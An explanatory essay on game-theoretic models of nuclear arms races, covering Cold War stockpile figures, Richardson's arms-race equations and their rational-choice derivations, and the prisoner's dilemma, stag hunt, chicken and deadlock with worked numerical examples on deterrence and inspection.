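# Game-theoretic models of nuclear arms races

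## What a nuclear arms race is and what a game-theoretic model does

In an arms race, rivals compete to acquire weapons, and each arms partly because of the other. The largest nuclear arms race so far was between the United States and the Soviet Union, and lasted from the late 1940s until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimate in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that states have built more than 125,000 nuclear warheads since 1945, and that these two countries built 97 percent of them.

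Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. Scholars have applied it to arms races to explain why two rivals keep building weapons when each would seem better off if both stopped. If they build at the same pace, neither gains on the other, but both have spent the money and both face a larger stock of weapons that an accident or a crisis could set off.

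Military planners faced this problem long before nuclear weapons existed. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built one, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent "a good deal of money" for no gain. The memorandum recommended building, because the worst outcome was for Russia alone to build. Jervis criticises it for leaving out the case in which neither side builds.

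### The Cold War totals

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 0 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 |
| 1967 (American peak) | 31,255 | 8,339 |
| 1986 (Soviet peak) | 23,317 | about 40,700 |
| 1991 | 19,008 | about 29,600 |

The American figures from 1962 onwards are official, while the Soviet figures and the American one for 1945 rest on estimates. The official figures come from *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021), published by NNSA, the agency in the US Department of Energy that looks after the warheads. They exclude retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. No comparable Soviet record is public. The estimates are by the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, whose year-by-year series appears in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table on the website of CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition.

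That series gives 45,000 Soviet warheads in 1986, about 5,800 more than the year before, though the count had not risen by as much as 2,000 in any of the previous five years. Retired weapons probably account for most of the increase. The notes to Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) put the number of retired but intact Soviet warheads at 4,277 in 1986 and 5,394 in 1991. The table subtracts these warheads from the series to make the Soviet figures comparable with the American ones. *Nuclear Numbers, Then and Now* (Vaynman and Williams, 2005) also gives a Soviet peak of just over 40,700.

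These totals do not fit the simplest picture of a race, in which both sides build up together. The United States built up first. *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (National Academy of Sciences, 1997) puts the American lead during the build-up at six to ten years and the fastest American growth at about 5,000 weapons a year. Between 1967 and 1986, the American stockpile shrank by a quarter while the Soviet one grew nearly fivefold, overtaking it in 1978. Part of the reason the totals fit poorly is that the number of warheads is a poor measure of an arsenal. The average yield of an American weapon peaked at more than a megaton (a million tons of TNT) and was only a little over 200 kilotons by the 1990s, so a rising or falling count can hide a change in what the weapons are for.

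The balance of numbers changed a good deal. But by the 1970s at the latest, neither government could buy the ability to attack the other and escape retaliation. By then each had far more weapons than it needed to wreck the other's cities. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons* estimates that in the early 1980s the warheads deliverable in a first strike could have destroyed more than 40 percent of the world's urban land.

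### First strikes, second strikes and counterforce

A first strike is a nuclear attack by the side that moves first, usually to destroy the opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can launch them. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after such an attack. A state that has it can deter a first strike, because the attacker would suffer unbearable damage in return. Second-strike capability depends on how many of the state's weapons would survive the attack, which may be fewer than it owns.

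Counterforce means weapons or plans aimed at the opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. These are the weapons that threaten the opponent's second strike, and they make its ability to retaliate depend more on how many weapons each side has. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state has 200 missiles and its rival has 200 warheads, each with a 90 percent chance of destroying the missile it attacks. If the rival fires one warhead at each missile, about 20 missiles survive. If it doubles its warheads to 400 and fires two at each missile, about two survive. The state then needs 300 missiles to get back to roughly 20 survivors, but the rival may well see the 100 new missiles as a threat to its own forces. The state could instead put missiles on submarines, where the rival cannot find them, and the rival's extra warheads would then add much less to the threat.

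During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet Union had far more nuclear warheads than it could expect to deliver to the United States. Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, counts about 3,300 Soviet warheads at the time, but only about 42 Soviet intercontinental missiles could reach the United States. The Soviet Union had no submarine-launched ballistic missiles that could reach it, and its 160 long-range bombers would have had to get through American and Canadian air defences. A full American attack would have used over 3,500 weapons. A Soviet planner had good reason to wonder what would remain to retaliate with, and so had a motive to build more weapons even without wanting to attack anyone.

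Norris also thinks the crisis was in one way less dangerous than a later one would have been. Once the two forces reached rough parity, they became tightly coupled, and war might have broken out as officials on each side responded to the other's precautions with sensible precautions of their own.

### Action and reaction, and the security dilemma

Action-reaction is the claim that one side's build-up causes the other side to build up, which in turn causes the first to build up further. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, popularised the idea in a 1967 speech. The claim doesn't depend on motive, since two governments bent on conquest could react to each other just as two frightened ones could.

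A security dilemma exists when the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, credits a 1950 article by the political scientist John Herz with identifying the concept but not developing it far. The standard account is by Jervis, who contrasts states with householders. A person who fears burglars can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states often have no equivalent. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any coast, cut off any trade and isolate any colony, whatever the British intended. Similarly, a government that acquires an accurate missile to deter an attack could also use it to begin one.

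An arms race does not necessarily make the states in it less secure. Jervis argued that a state which arms ends up less secure because others arm in reply. Glaser objects that this shows only that the state is less secure than it was just after its own build-up, not that it is less secure than before it started. If the reply merely restores the old balance, both sides have only lost money. For their security to fall as well, something else must change, for instance if the new weapons favour whoever strikes first or if each government reads the other's build-up as a sign of hostile intent.

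### What a game is

In game theory, a game has players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers that rank the outcomes for each player, taking into account everything that player cares about. In models of arms races, the players are usually two states. Treating a whole state as one player with one set of preferences is a large assumption. The choice may be just whether to build weapons, and the payoffs combine safety, expense and whatever a state might gain by being stronger. Many models also specify the order of moves and what each player knows.

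Suppose two cafés on the same square each make £100 a day. Either can pay £20 a day for leaflets. A café that advertises alone takes £40 of trade from the other, so it makes £120 and its rival makes £60. If both advertise, the leaflets cancel out and each makes £80.

If the rival café does not advertise, an owner who hands out leaflets brings in £120 instead of £100. If the rival does advertise, the owner brings in £80 with leaflets instead of £60 without them. Advertising is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a player whatever the other does. Both owners advertise, and the result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. An owner who stopped alone would fall from £80 to £60. Each owner has chosen correctly, but both would prefer the £100 they would bring in if neither advertised.

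One payoff changes if the leaflets are so unpleasant about the other café that most of the customers it loses go home instead of crossing the square. The silent café still loses £40, but the lone advertiser gains only £10, less than the leaflets cost, and makes £90. Advertising is no longer dominant. An owner who expects silence does best by staying silent (£100 against £90), and an owner who expects leaflets does best by printing some (£80 against £60). There are two Nash equilibria, one in which both owners print leaflets and one in which neither does, and which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other.

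If missiles replace the leaflets, the first version is the prisoner's dilemma and the second is the stag hunt. In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, the economist Smith (2020) names two especially influential ways of modelling arms races. One is the two-person game, particularly the prisoner's dilemma, and the other is a pair of equations by the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson.

A visitor who saw both cafés handing out leaflets and making £80 could not tell which version the owners were in, but the owners' reasons differ between the two, and so does the remedy. In the second version, a believable promise by one owner not to advertise would be enough to make the other stop. In the first, it would only make advertising more profitable for the other owner. Game-theoretic models of arms races are useful mainly for drawing this kind of distinction. They show which assumptions are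 enough to lead both sides to build weapons, and which single change to those assumptions would alter that result, though they cannot establish what any government wanted.

### What a fear-based explanation has to show

Fear drives an arms race when both sides build because each is afraid of being the only one to hold back. This is true of a real case only if each side would prefer mutual restraint to mutual building, each builds because it expects the other to build, and that expectation is reasonable given what that side could know.

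Asserting a preference for mutual restraint is easier than observing it, because governments in a race rarely face restraint as an explicit option. The 1903 memorandum leaves mutual restraint off its list rather than ranking it low, so a historian who had only that document could not say where its author would have ranked it.

Expectations help explain an arms race only if they affect a government's decision to build. A government that would build even if it were certain of the other's restraint may sincerely fear its rival, but that fear doesn't determine its choice. This is the case in the prisoner's dilemma, strictly read, because each player does better by building whatever the other does. Jervis notes that the players have offensive as well as defensive reasons to abandon cooperation, so a race with this structure involves both fear and the temptation to gain an advantage.

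How strongly a state must expect its rival to build before it builds too depends on what it would lose by holding back alone. Jervis's example is the American debate over whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a wide enough margin of safety that a Soviet lead would not endanger it, so it could wait and see. Supporters held that if the Soviets got there first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Someone who believes that will build on a fairly small suspicion that the other side will.

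Whether the expectation is reasonable is the hardest of the three to settle. A state can reasonably doubt even a rival that is peaceful today, because the rival's leaders cannot bind their successors, as Jervis points out, and the rival may itself act out of distrust. Kristensen and Norris add that secrecy about arsenals breeds mistrust and misunderstanding. But such doubt does not by itself justify thinking worse of a rival than before. Jervis observed that states often cannot infer motives from weapons and so tend to assume the worst. Glaser argues that this inference is flawed, because a government that has learned nothing new should not change its assessment. If leaders routinely make that error, the race comes from misjudgement, and a model with rational players has not explained it. A rational explanation must show either that the build-up itself conveys information or that a small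 initial doubt can grow.

Other explanations do not depend on any of this. One is greed, Glaser's word for a wish to expand for reasons other than security. A greedy state would arm even if it felt completely safe. Another is domestic interests, meaning armed services, firms and ministries that gain from new weapons whatever the rival does. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) lists rivalry between the armed services among three main causes of the American stockpile's growth. A third is technological momentum. Laboratories develop the next weapon because they can, and governments then find a use for it.

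Several causes can drive a buildup at once, and warhead totals alone don't show which ones did. Smith calls this an identification problem, meaning that quite different models predict the same data. When two arsenals grow exponentially side by side, the governments may be reacting to each other, to pressures within their own countries, or to a third country.

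## Richardson's equations: arming as an automatic reaction

Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker physicist who made major contributions to the mathematics of weather and turbulence. He began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War, and published a first version in 1919. The work reached a wide audience only in 1960, seven years after his death, with the book *Arms and Insecurity*. Smith thinks the equations have since influenced ideas about arms races much as supply and demand curves influence ideas about markets.

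The model has two states. The first has a level of arms x, the second has a level of arms y, and t is time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which one state's arsenal is changing. It is positive when the arsenal is growing and negative when it is shrinking.

The term ky is the reaction. The more arms the rival has, the faster the state builds, and k measures how strongly it responds. If k is 0.6 a year, every 10 units of the rival's arms add 6 units a year to the state's own building. The term −ax is fatigue, which slows building because of the expense of the arms the state already has. The last term, g, is grievance, which covers whatever would make a state arm even against an unarmed rival. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (Richardson 1951), it stands for feelings "not about arms but about the treaty-situation". It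 can be negative if the state is content with how things are. The letters l, b and h are the corresponding constants for the second state.

The terms k and l therefore mainly represent fear of the rival's weapons, and g and h mainly represent greed. Richardson suspected that people often confuse the two. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* quote his opinion that much of what observers blame on aggressive intentions is only defensiveness.

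### Where the arms settle, and when they do not

Arms stop changing when both rates are zero, which means that ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Putting the second equation into the first gives the levels at which both sides would stand still:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl)

The two states will not necessarily reach these levels. Suppose both are there and the first state acquires one extra unit and keeps it. The second state will build until fatigue balances the new threat, which takes l/b extra units. The first state will respond with k/a units for each of those, or kl/ab in all. If kl is smaller than ab, each response is smaller than the one before and the disturbance dies away, but if kl is larger, the responses grow. The balance is therefore stable only if ab exceeds kl, meaning that fatigue on the two sides outweighs reaction.

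The full solution confirms this. If X is the first state's distance from its balance level, eliminating y from the two equations gives X″ + (a + b)X′ + (ab − kl)X = 0, where each dash means a rate of change. Every solution shrinks towards zero when ab exceeds kl, but one part of the solution grows exponentially when kl exceeds ab.

In this example, two identical states have a = b = 1 and g = h = 10, and both start with no arms. Each column of the table gives the arms of either state, calculated from the equations in one-year steps.

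| Year | k = l = 0.6 | k = l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 22 |
| 3 | 19.6 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 21.8 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 23.1 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 24.8 | 259.6 |

In the first year, each state builds 10 units out of grievance alone. In the second year, with k at 0.6, each adds 6 units in reaction and 10 out of grievance, while fatigue removes 10, leaving 16. Each state's total approaches 25 over time. With k at 1.2, the second-year reaction adds 12 units instead of 6, and the yearly increase grows by a fifth each year. Richardson's equations are continuous rather than yearly, which changes the figures for particular years but not the long-run outcome.

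A state with no rival would settle at 10 units in this example, so 15 of the 25 units come from the two states reacting to each other. That share rises steeply as the states react more strongly. A stable balance can therefore involve very large arsenals, such as 100 units on each side at k = l = 0.9.

Stability depends only on the product of the two states' reactions, so a weak reaction by one can offset a strong reaction by the other. If k is 1.5 and l is 0.5, the product is 0.75 and their arms levels settle at 100 and 60. If l rises to 0.7, the product exceeds 1 and both states build without limit.

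Grievance does not appear in the stability condition, so doubling g and h in the first example doubles the settled level to 50 but does not set off a runaway race. But grievance does make disarmament temporary. If both states scrapped all their arms overnight, each would start building again at a rate equal to its grievance.

The case that comes closest to a race driven by fear alone is one in which both states are content and have no quarrel, but react strongly to each other's weapons. With g = h = −10 and k = l = 1.2, the balance lies at 50 units each, and it is unstable. Two states that begin with 60 units each will each add 2 units in the first year and more every year after that, while two that begin with 40 will start to disarm, even though the pairs differ only in how many weapons they started with.

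The balance in the table's unstable example lies at −50, a negative level of arms. Richardson made sense of negative values by treating x and y as threats minus cooperation, and he measured cooperation by exports to the other side. He used this version when he fitted the equations to European defence budgets from before the First World War. On this reading, two states that start above the balance would drift towards ever more arms, and two that start below it towards ever closer cooperation.

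### No one decides anything

Unlike the owners in the café example, who each compared what they would earn with and without leaflets, the states in Richardson's models do not compare options. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) points out that these states react automatically and make no decisions about arming or attacking.

Richardson knew this. Smith quotes his remark that the equations merely describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". In his 1951 article he defended treating large groups as if they followed fixed laws, arguing that they behave more regularly than individuals do, but he called the treatment a caricature. He counted only three great arms races, two that had ended in the world wars and one still going on, and thought these were too few to support reliable statistical conclusions, so in that article he worked from motives instead. Governments arm partly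 to overawe their enemies, a motive the basic equations leave out, so he allowed for a state that submits instead of arming.

Governments sometimes arm by rule. Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. Smith gives this as an example of the kind of reaction Richardson described. But the British government chose that rule, presumably for a reason, and could have dropped it.

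The lack of choice matters a good deal for an explanation based on fear, which depends on what each state prefers and expects. Richardson's states have no preferences over outcomes, so we cannot ask whether they would prefer that both stop. They also have no expectations, since they respond to the weapons the rival has now. According to *An Optimal Control Model of Arms Races* (Gillespie, Zinnes and colleagues, 1977), critics had long objected that the model leaves out nations' goals. By then several economists and engineers had tried adding goals to see whether they would get the same equations.

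### Getting the equations back from choice

In *Some simple models of arms races*, Intriligator (1964) drew a curve for each state, showing the stock of weapons that would suit it best for every stock the other might have. Richardson's two equilibrium conditions, ax = ky + g and by = lx + h, are straight-line examples of such curves. It is harder to explain where the curves come from.

Building on earlier work by Brito, Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, derive Richardson's equations from a model in which each country divides its national product between consumption and weapons. Each country values both consumption and security, and gives later years less weight. Its security rises with its own weapons and falls with its rival's. It buys weapons until the security it would gain from one more is worth no more than the consumption it would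 give up to buy and maintain it. If a rival's build-up makes the next weapon more valuable, the country buys more, so the reaction Richardson assumed follows from the country's choice between consumption and security.

The model's account of security is specific to nuclear war. Military planners in each country work out how they would fight a missile war, and political leaders value weapons by how that war would turn out. In the model, a country that attacks both missiles and cities does best to fire at missiles first and then switch once to cities.

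To show that a balance exists, Brito and Intriligator assume that each additional weapon adds less security than the one before. Otherwise a country might never have enough. To show that the balance is stable, they make the more doubtful assumption that each country is short-sighted and takes the rival's current stock as given. If countries instead project the rival's future stock from its current size and growth rate, and buy accordingly, the balance may not be stable. So the result closest to Richardson's comes from states that choose how much to arm but do not look far ahead.

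Simaan and Cruz (1975), in *Formulation of Richardson's Model of Arms Race from a Differential Game Viewpoint*, model the arms race as a differential game, in which players choose continuously and every choice changes the situation both will face later. Their companion paper, *Nash Equilibrium Strategies for the Problem of Armament Race and Control*, uses a game played in separate stages. It assumes that each state can see the current stocks and adjust to them, and that a state's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. Under these assumptions, the Nash equilibrium policies produce a system with the same structure as Richardson's. Someone who knew the states' loss functions could then calculate k and a instead of guessing them.

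This result depends on the costs being squares. If the total cost of missing a target is a square, the marginal cost, meaning the cost of missing it by a little more, rises in a straight line, so states weighing such costs also respond in straight lines. With other costs, the best response would usually be a curve, and Richardson's equations would at most approximate it near the balance.

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1987), in *Perfect equilibrium in a model of competitive arms accumulation*, carried the derivation through with an explicit economy behind it. Each government dislikes taxing its people to pay for weapons, and it wants a certain lead over its rival. Missing that lead costs it security, again with a square. In equilibrium each government spends a fixed amount s, plus an amount r for every unit by which the rival is ahead. Weapons wear out at a rate w. For the first state this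 gives

dx/dt = s + r(y − x) − wx = ry − (r + w)x + s

which is Richardson's equation with k = r, a = r + w and g = s. Every letter now has a source. The reaction depends on how sharply security suffers as the state falls short of the lead it wants, and grievance comes from wanting a lead in the first place. What Richardson called fatigue turns out to be mostly the same reaction seen from the other side, plus wear and tear.

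But arsenals in this system can never grow without limit. The product ab is (r + w)², which is always larger than r², so the stability condition holds however strongly the states react. Making the governments more anxious raises k, but it raises a by the same amount. The equation also has the same form as a variant Richardson had considered, in which each state responds to the gap between the two arsenals. He called this rivalry, as opposed to fear, and judged it inadequate on its own because it always leads to stable arsenals, whereas "arms races do occur". That seems too quick, since most people would call a long buildup to a high, stable level an arms race. Still, this derivation supports only half of Richardson's model, because it gives rational states that build up and stop but none that build without limit.

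The two governments arm because each wants a lead over the other, which they cannot both have. If neither wants a lead, s is zero and both let their weapons wear out until none are left. A government might want a lead as a margin of safety or as a means of conquest. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the model does not clearly derive arming from fear either.

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw also found that both sides hold fewer weapons when each can see the other's than when each commits at the start to a fixed programme of spending. A government that knows its rival is watching expects an extra missile to provoke more missiles in reply, so the missile is worth less to it and it buys fewer. Foresight therefore reduces the number of weapons in this model, whereas it threatened the balance in Brito and Intriligator's. The results probably differ because Brito and Intriligator's states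 extend a trend, while van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's know exactly how the rival will respond.

### Slow reactions

So far both states have reacted at once. Real governments need time to find out what the rival has done, argue about it and build something. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, study what happens if building today depends on arms as they stood some time ago. They credit the idea to an earlier model by Hill. With a lag of τ, the first equation becomes

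dx/dt = ky(t − τ) − ax(t − τ) + g

where y(t − τ) is the rival's arms τ years earlier, and the second equation changes in the same way. The condition that ab exceed kl is now no longer enough. Writing D for ab − kl, the balance is stable only if the lag is shorter than

(π / 4D) × [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4D)]

In the example that settled at 25, this limit is about 0.98 years. Hill had put it three times as high, at about 2.95 years, and Faria and Martynyuk corrected the error.

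Past the limit, the arms levels swing back and forth around the balance. When the states are identical, the swing begins in the gap between them. Suppose one state is 10 units behind and orders weapons to catch up. It keeps ordering more throughout the lag because it is still acting on the old figure, so it overshoots, and then the other state does the same. Just past the limit, one full swing takes about four times the lag. In the equation above, the swings keep growing. Faria and Martynyuk also consider versions in which hostility does not rise linearly with arms, where the swings can settle into a regular cycle. In other versions the cycle is unstable, and a large enough shock sends the two states away from the balance permanently.

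Their conclusion that peace is impossible beyond a certain reaction time, even if both sides want it, holds only if each state responds late to its own arms as well as to its rival's. If only the information about the rival is late, and fatigue depends on the state's current arms, then ab > kl is enough for stability however long the lag. In the example, each state would answer a past increase of 10 units by its rival with at most 6 of its own, whatever the delay.

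Slow intelligence about the rival is therefore not enough to cause the cycles. Long construction times could cause them if planners look only at the weapons already in service and forget the ones on order. Some governments may have done that. But counting the orders would remove much of the problem, so this explanation also depends on planners not stopping to think.

### What the letters stand for

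A more basic objection is that no one can say for certain what Richardson's constants measure. He knew what every symbol referred to in his equations for fluids, but he did not specify this in the same way for arms races. Smith gives three possible readings of a and b alone: fatigue, as Richardson had it; the speed at which a government moves towards a level of arms it has already decided on; or bureaucratic inertia. The equation looks the same in each case, but the remedy differs. To slow a race, a government would have to make arms more of a burden on the first reading and change its target on the second.

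The other symbols are just as poorly defined. The level x could be a budget, a count of warheads or the accuracy of missiles, and the time unit could be a month or a century. This makes the model hard to refute, because a defender can always respond to a failed prediction by saying that the critic measured the wrong thing. It also means that there are no obvious expected values of a and k to compare with estimates from real data.

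Smith accepts most of this but replies that the vagueness has also made the equations useful. Economists tend to treat them like supply and demand, as a way of organising questions rather than an exact description. Anyone who tries to apply them has to decide who is reacting to whom, in what kind of weapon, how fast, under what budget and whether the process will stop by itself. Arms races may result from particular human decisions and follow no general law. Smith suggests that the equations would still have some value in that case, because they lead people to the right questions.

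This defence of the equations is fair, but it treats them only as a tool and not as an explanation. The stability condition seems worth keeping because it shows how two states with no quarrel could still drive up each other's arms levels. But k would be positive both for a state that answers new missiles to protect its ability to retaliate and for one that does so to protect its ability to attack. Those two states would respond very differently to an offer of mutual restraint, and the equations don't distinguish between them.

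## Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt: two reasons for both sides to build

A model must include what each state wants if it is to distinguish arming out of fear from arming to get ahead. In the simplest such model, two states choose at the same time whether to build new weapons or refrain, each without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs depend on three numbers: the cost of building, c, the value of a lead over the rival, m, and the loss from falling behind, d.

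| | The rival refrains | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| The state refrains | 0 | −d |
| The state builds | m − c | −c |

The table shows the payoffs to the state choosing the row, and the rival's payoffs are symmetric. If both build, neither gets a lead and each is c worse off than if neither had built, as with the railways in the 1903 memorandum. The quantity c covers everything a state dislikes about building, including the money and any greater risk of an accident.

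Building is the better choice against a rival that refrains if m is greater than c (temptation), and against a rival that builds if d is greater than c (fear).

### Temptation and fear

Let c be 3 and d be 10, and suppose that a lead is worth 5. A state that builds alone gets 2, which is more than the 0 it gets from mutual restraint. If both build, each gets −3, which is still more than the −10 a state gets when it alone refrains. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because building is the dominant strategy for both states, but when both build they end up with −3 each instead of the 0 they could have had.

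Now suppose that a lead is worth only 1. Building alone brings −2, so a state that is sure of its rival's restraint prefers to refrain too, but it still prefers building to falling behind. This is the stag hunt, which requires m < c < d. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Every hunter prefers the stag, but as Jervis explains, one may still leave because he thinks another might lose control at the sight of a rabbit or might distrust someone else in the party.

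What a state does in the stag hunt therefore depends on p, the chance it gives to the rival building. It expects (1 − p)(m − c) − pc if it builds and −pd if it refrains, so it will build if

p ≥ (c − m) / (d − m)

With these numbers the threshold is 2/9, or about 22 percent. A state that is 75 percent confident of its rival's restraint still sees a 25 percent chance that the rival will build, so it will build too, even though it likes mutual restraint best. If the rival reasons the same way, both will build, and each will see the other's buildup as proof that it was right to do so.

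The threshold falls quickly as the loss from falling behind grows. If that loss is 100 instead of 10, a 2 percent chance that the rival will build is enough to justify building. If it is only 4, the state can hold back until the chance reaches two in three. In these terms, the two sides in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb put very different values on d.

As with the two cafés, the outcome does not show which game the states are in. If a state had a reliable guarantee that its rival would not build, it would stop building in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma it would build anyway and get its payoff of 2.

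People often confuse the two games. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2023) use the Cold War as an example of the prisoner's dilemma, but the reason they give for building is the one that applies in a stag hunt: both countries kept building because neither could be sure that the other wasn't.

Fear can still be the stronger motive in a prisoner's dilemma. In the example, the state avoids a loss of 7 by building if the rival builds, and gains only 2 by building if the rival refrains. The gain of 2 would still be enough to make it build even if it were sure the rival would refrain.

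Both states will build even if only one is tempted to seek a lead. Suppose a lead is worth 5 to one state and 1 to the other. The first will build whatever the second does, and the second, knowing this, will build to avoid losing 10. Some historical races may have followed this pattern. George Downs, in the encyclopedia entry *Arms Race*, reports that researchers studying several naval races of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries found that each involved a weaker challenger trying to gain power and a stronger state defending the status quo.

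### Chicken and deadlock

Other values of m, c and d produce two more games that often come up in writing about arms races.

| Game | Condition | Example (m, c, d) | Build alone | Both refrain | Both build | Refrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | m and d both above c | 5, 3, 10 | 2 | 0 | −3 | −10 |
| Stag hunt | m below c, d above c | 1, 3, 10 | −2 | 0 | −3 | −10 |
| Chicken | m above c, d below c | 5, 3, 2 | 2 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
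| Deadlock | c below zero | 5, −1, 10 | 6 | 0 | 1 | −10 |

In chicken, both states do worst if both build, so each wants to build only if the other will not. Each therefore tries to convince the other that it will build regardless. Jervis warns that making a breakdown of cooperation more harmful, which usually encourages states to cooperate, can turn their relationship into chicken if it goes too far.

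In deadlock, both states prefer building together to refraining together. That can happen only if building is worth something in itself, for instance because it keeps shipyards busy or supplies weapons the state also needs against a third country. Two states in deadlock have nothing to gain from an arms control treaty with each other. If c is positive and greater than both m and d, neither state builds, regardless of what it expects the other to do.

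### Playing more than once

Governments make decisions about weapons repeatedly, and this can sustain restraint even in the prisoner's dilemma. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) lists both the payoffs and the "shadow of the future" among the conditions that determine whether states cooperate.

Suppose each state refrains from building until the other builds, then builds in every later period. A state that cheats gets 2 in the first period and −3 in every later one. The weight it gives to the later losses depends on its discount factor, δ, the number by which it multiplies a payoff for each period it has to wait. A state with a discount factor of 0.9 treats a loss of 10 next period like a loss of 9 now. The factor can also account for the chance that the rivalry will end before the payoff arrives.

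A loss of 3 in every period from the next one on is worth 3δ/(1 − δ) today. Cheating does not pay if this is at least 2, which requires a discount factor of at least 0.4. In general the requirement is

δ ≥ (m − c) / m

The threat is credible because building is the best reply to a rival that will now always build.

This assumes that the rival notices the new weapons after one period. If detection takes four periods, the side that cheats receives a payoff of 2 four times before the retaliation starts. The condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.4, so the discount factor must be at least about 0.8. Restraint requires more patience when a lead is worth more. If m is 30, the discount factor must be at least 0.9 when detection takes one period and at least about 0.97 when it takes four.

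Restraint also requires that neither side knows when the game will end. If both know which round is last, both build in that round because no one can retaliate afterward. Restraint in the second-to-last round therefore earns nothing, so both build then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Even when the condition holds, restraint is possible but not certain. If one state expects the other to build forever, its best reply is to do the same. Jervis observed that an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can be analysed much like a stag hunt, and a numerical example supports this. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8 and each state plans either to refrain until it detects the other building or to build from the start and never stop. The table shows the total discounted payoff to the state choosing the row.

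| Detection takes | The state's plan | The rival refrains until it detects building | The rival always builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One period | Refrain until it detects building | 0 | −22 |
| One period | Always build | −10 | −15 |
| Four periods | Refrain until it detects building | 0 | −35.7 |
| Four periods | Always build | −0.2 | −15 |

If cheating is detected after one period, the payoffs rank in the same order as in the stag hunt. A state does best to refrain if it thinks the chance that its rival is determined to build is below 10/17, or about 59 percent. If detection takes four periods, the order is the same, but the threshold drops to about 1 percent. Slow detection leaves the cheater with almost no loss and greatly increases the loss to the state it cheats.

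### What inspection can do

Considering only the discount factor therefore understates the value of inspection. A factor of 0.8 is just enough for restraint to survive a lag of four periods, but only if each side is almost certain that the other intends to keep the bargain. If the lag is cut to one period, restraint can survive considerable distrust.

In a single stag hunt, inspection can help without any threat of retaliation. If a state will learn of its rival's programme early enough to catch up, falling behind harms it less. If inspection cuts d from 10 to 4, for example, the state can accept up to a two-in-three chance that the rival will build, instead of 22 percent. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the same cut does not change the state's best choice, since building still brings 2 instead of 0 against a rival that refrains and −3 instead of −4 against one that builds. In that game,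 inspection can discourage building only if the state faces some penalty when inspectors find new weapons.

Jervis argues, roughly, that when each side will cooperate if it expects the other to, inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later dangers, though it can't guarantee that the rival will stay peaceful. Breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones helps for a similar reason. If a treaty cuts forces in ten equal stages and each side checks the other before moving on, a state whose rival cheats at the first stage risks only a tenth as much as it would if all the cuts came at once.

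A state can also lower its rival's d. Jervis recalls that some American defence analysts in the late 1950s and early 1960s argued that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. A Soviet government that feared a surprise attack less would have less reason to build on suspicion alone. In return, the United States would have to give up some of its ability to coerce the Soviet Union.

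Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. He wants models in which each player's choice can depend on what it knows of the other's. This is a reasonable objection to the single game, since a missile programme takes years and the rival can often see it coming. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, reply that a repeated game already allows for this. If a state can observe and answer a move within a week, the analyst can treat the race as one game a week. A yearly discount factor of 0.8 becomes a weekly one of about 0.996, which makes restraint easy to sustain in the examples above. The reply works only if states can observe and respond that fast.

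### Which games lead to races

Downs and colleagues treat an arms race as continual defection, with both sides building round after round. They reject chicken as too unstable to model this, because a state that expects its rival to keep building does better to stop. When each side knows what the other wants and can see what it does, the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock are the clearest sources of a lasting race. Two states that know they are in a stag hunt have every reason not to build.

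Downs and colleagues note that under imperfect information, some of the games they set aside can lead to races after all. They examine four sources of uncertainty: states misrepresent what they want, their intelligence is poor, they misinterpret what they see, and governments do not fully control their own forces. Any of these could push p above 2/9 in the stag hunt. A state may also be unsure which game its rival is playing. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004), discussed in the next section, bases its model on that uncertainty.

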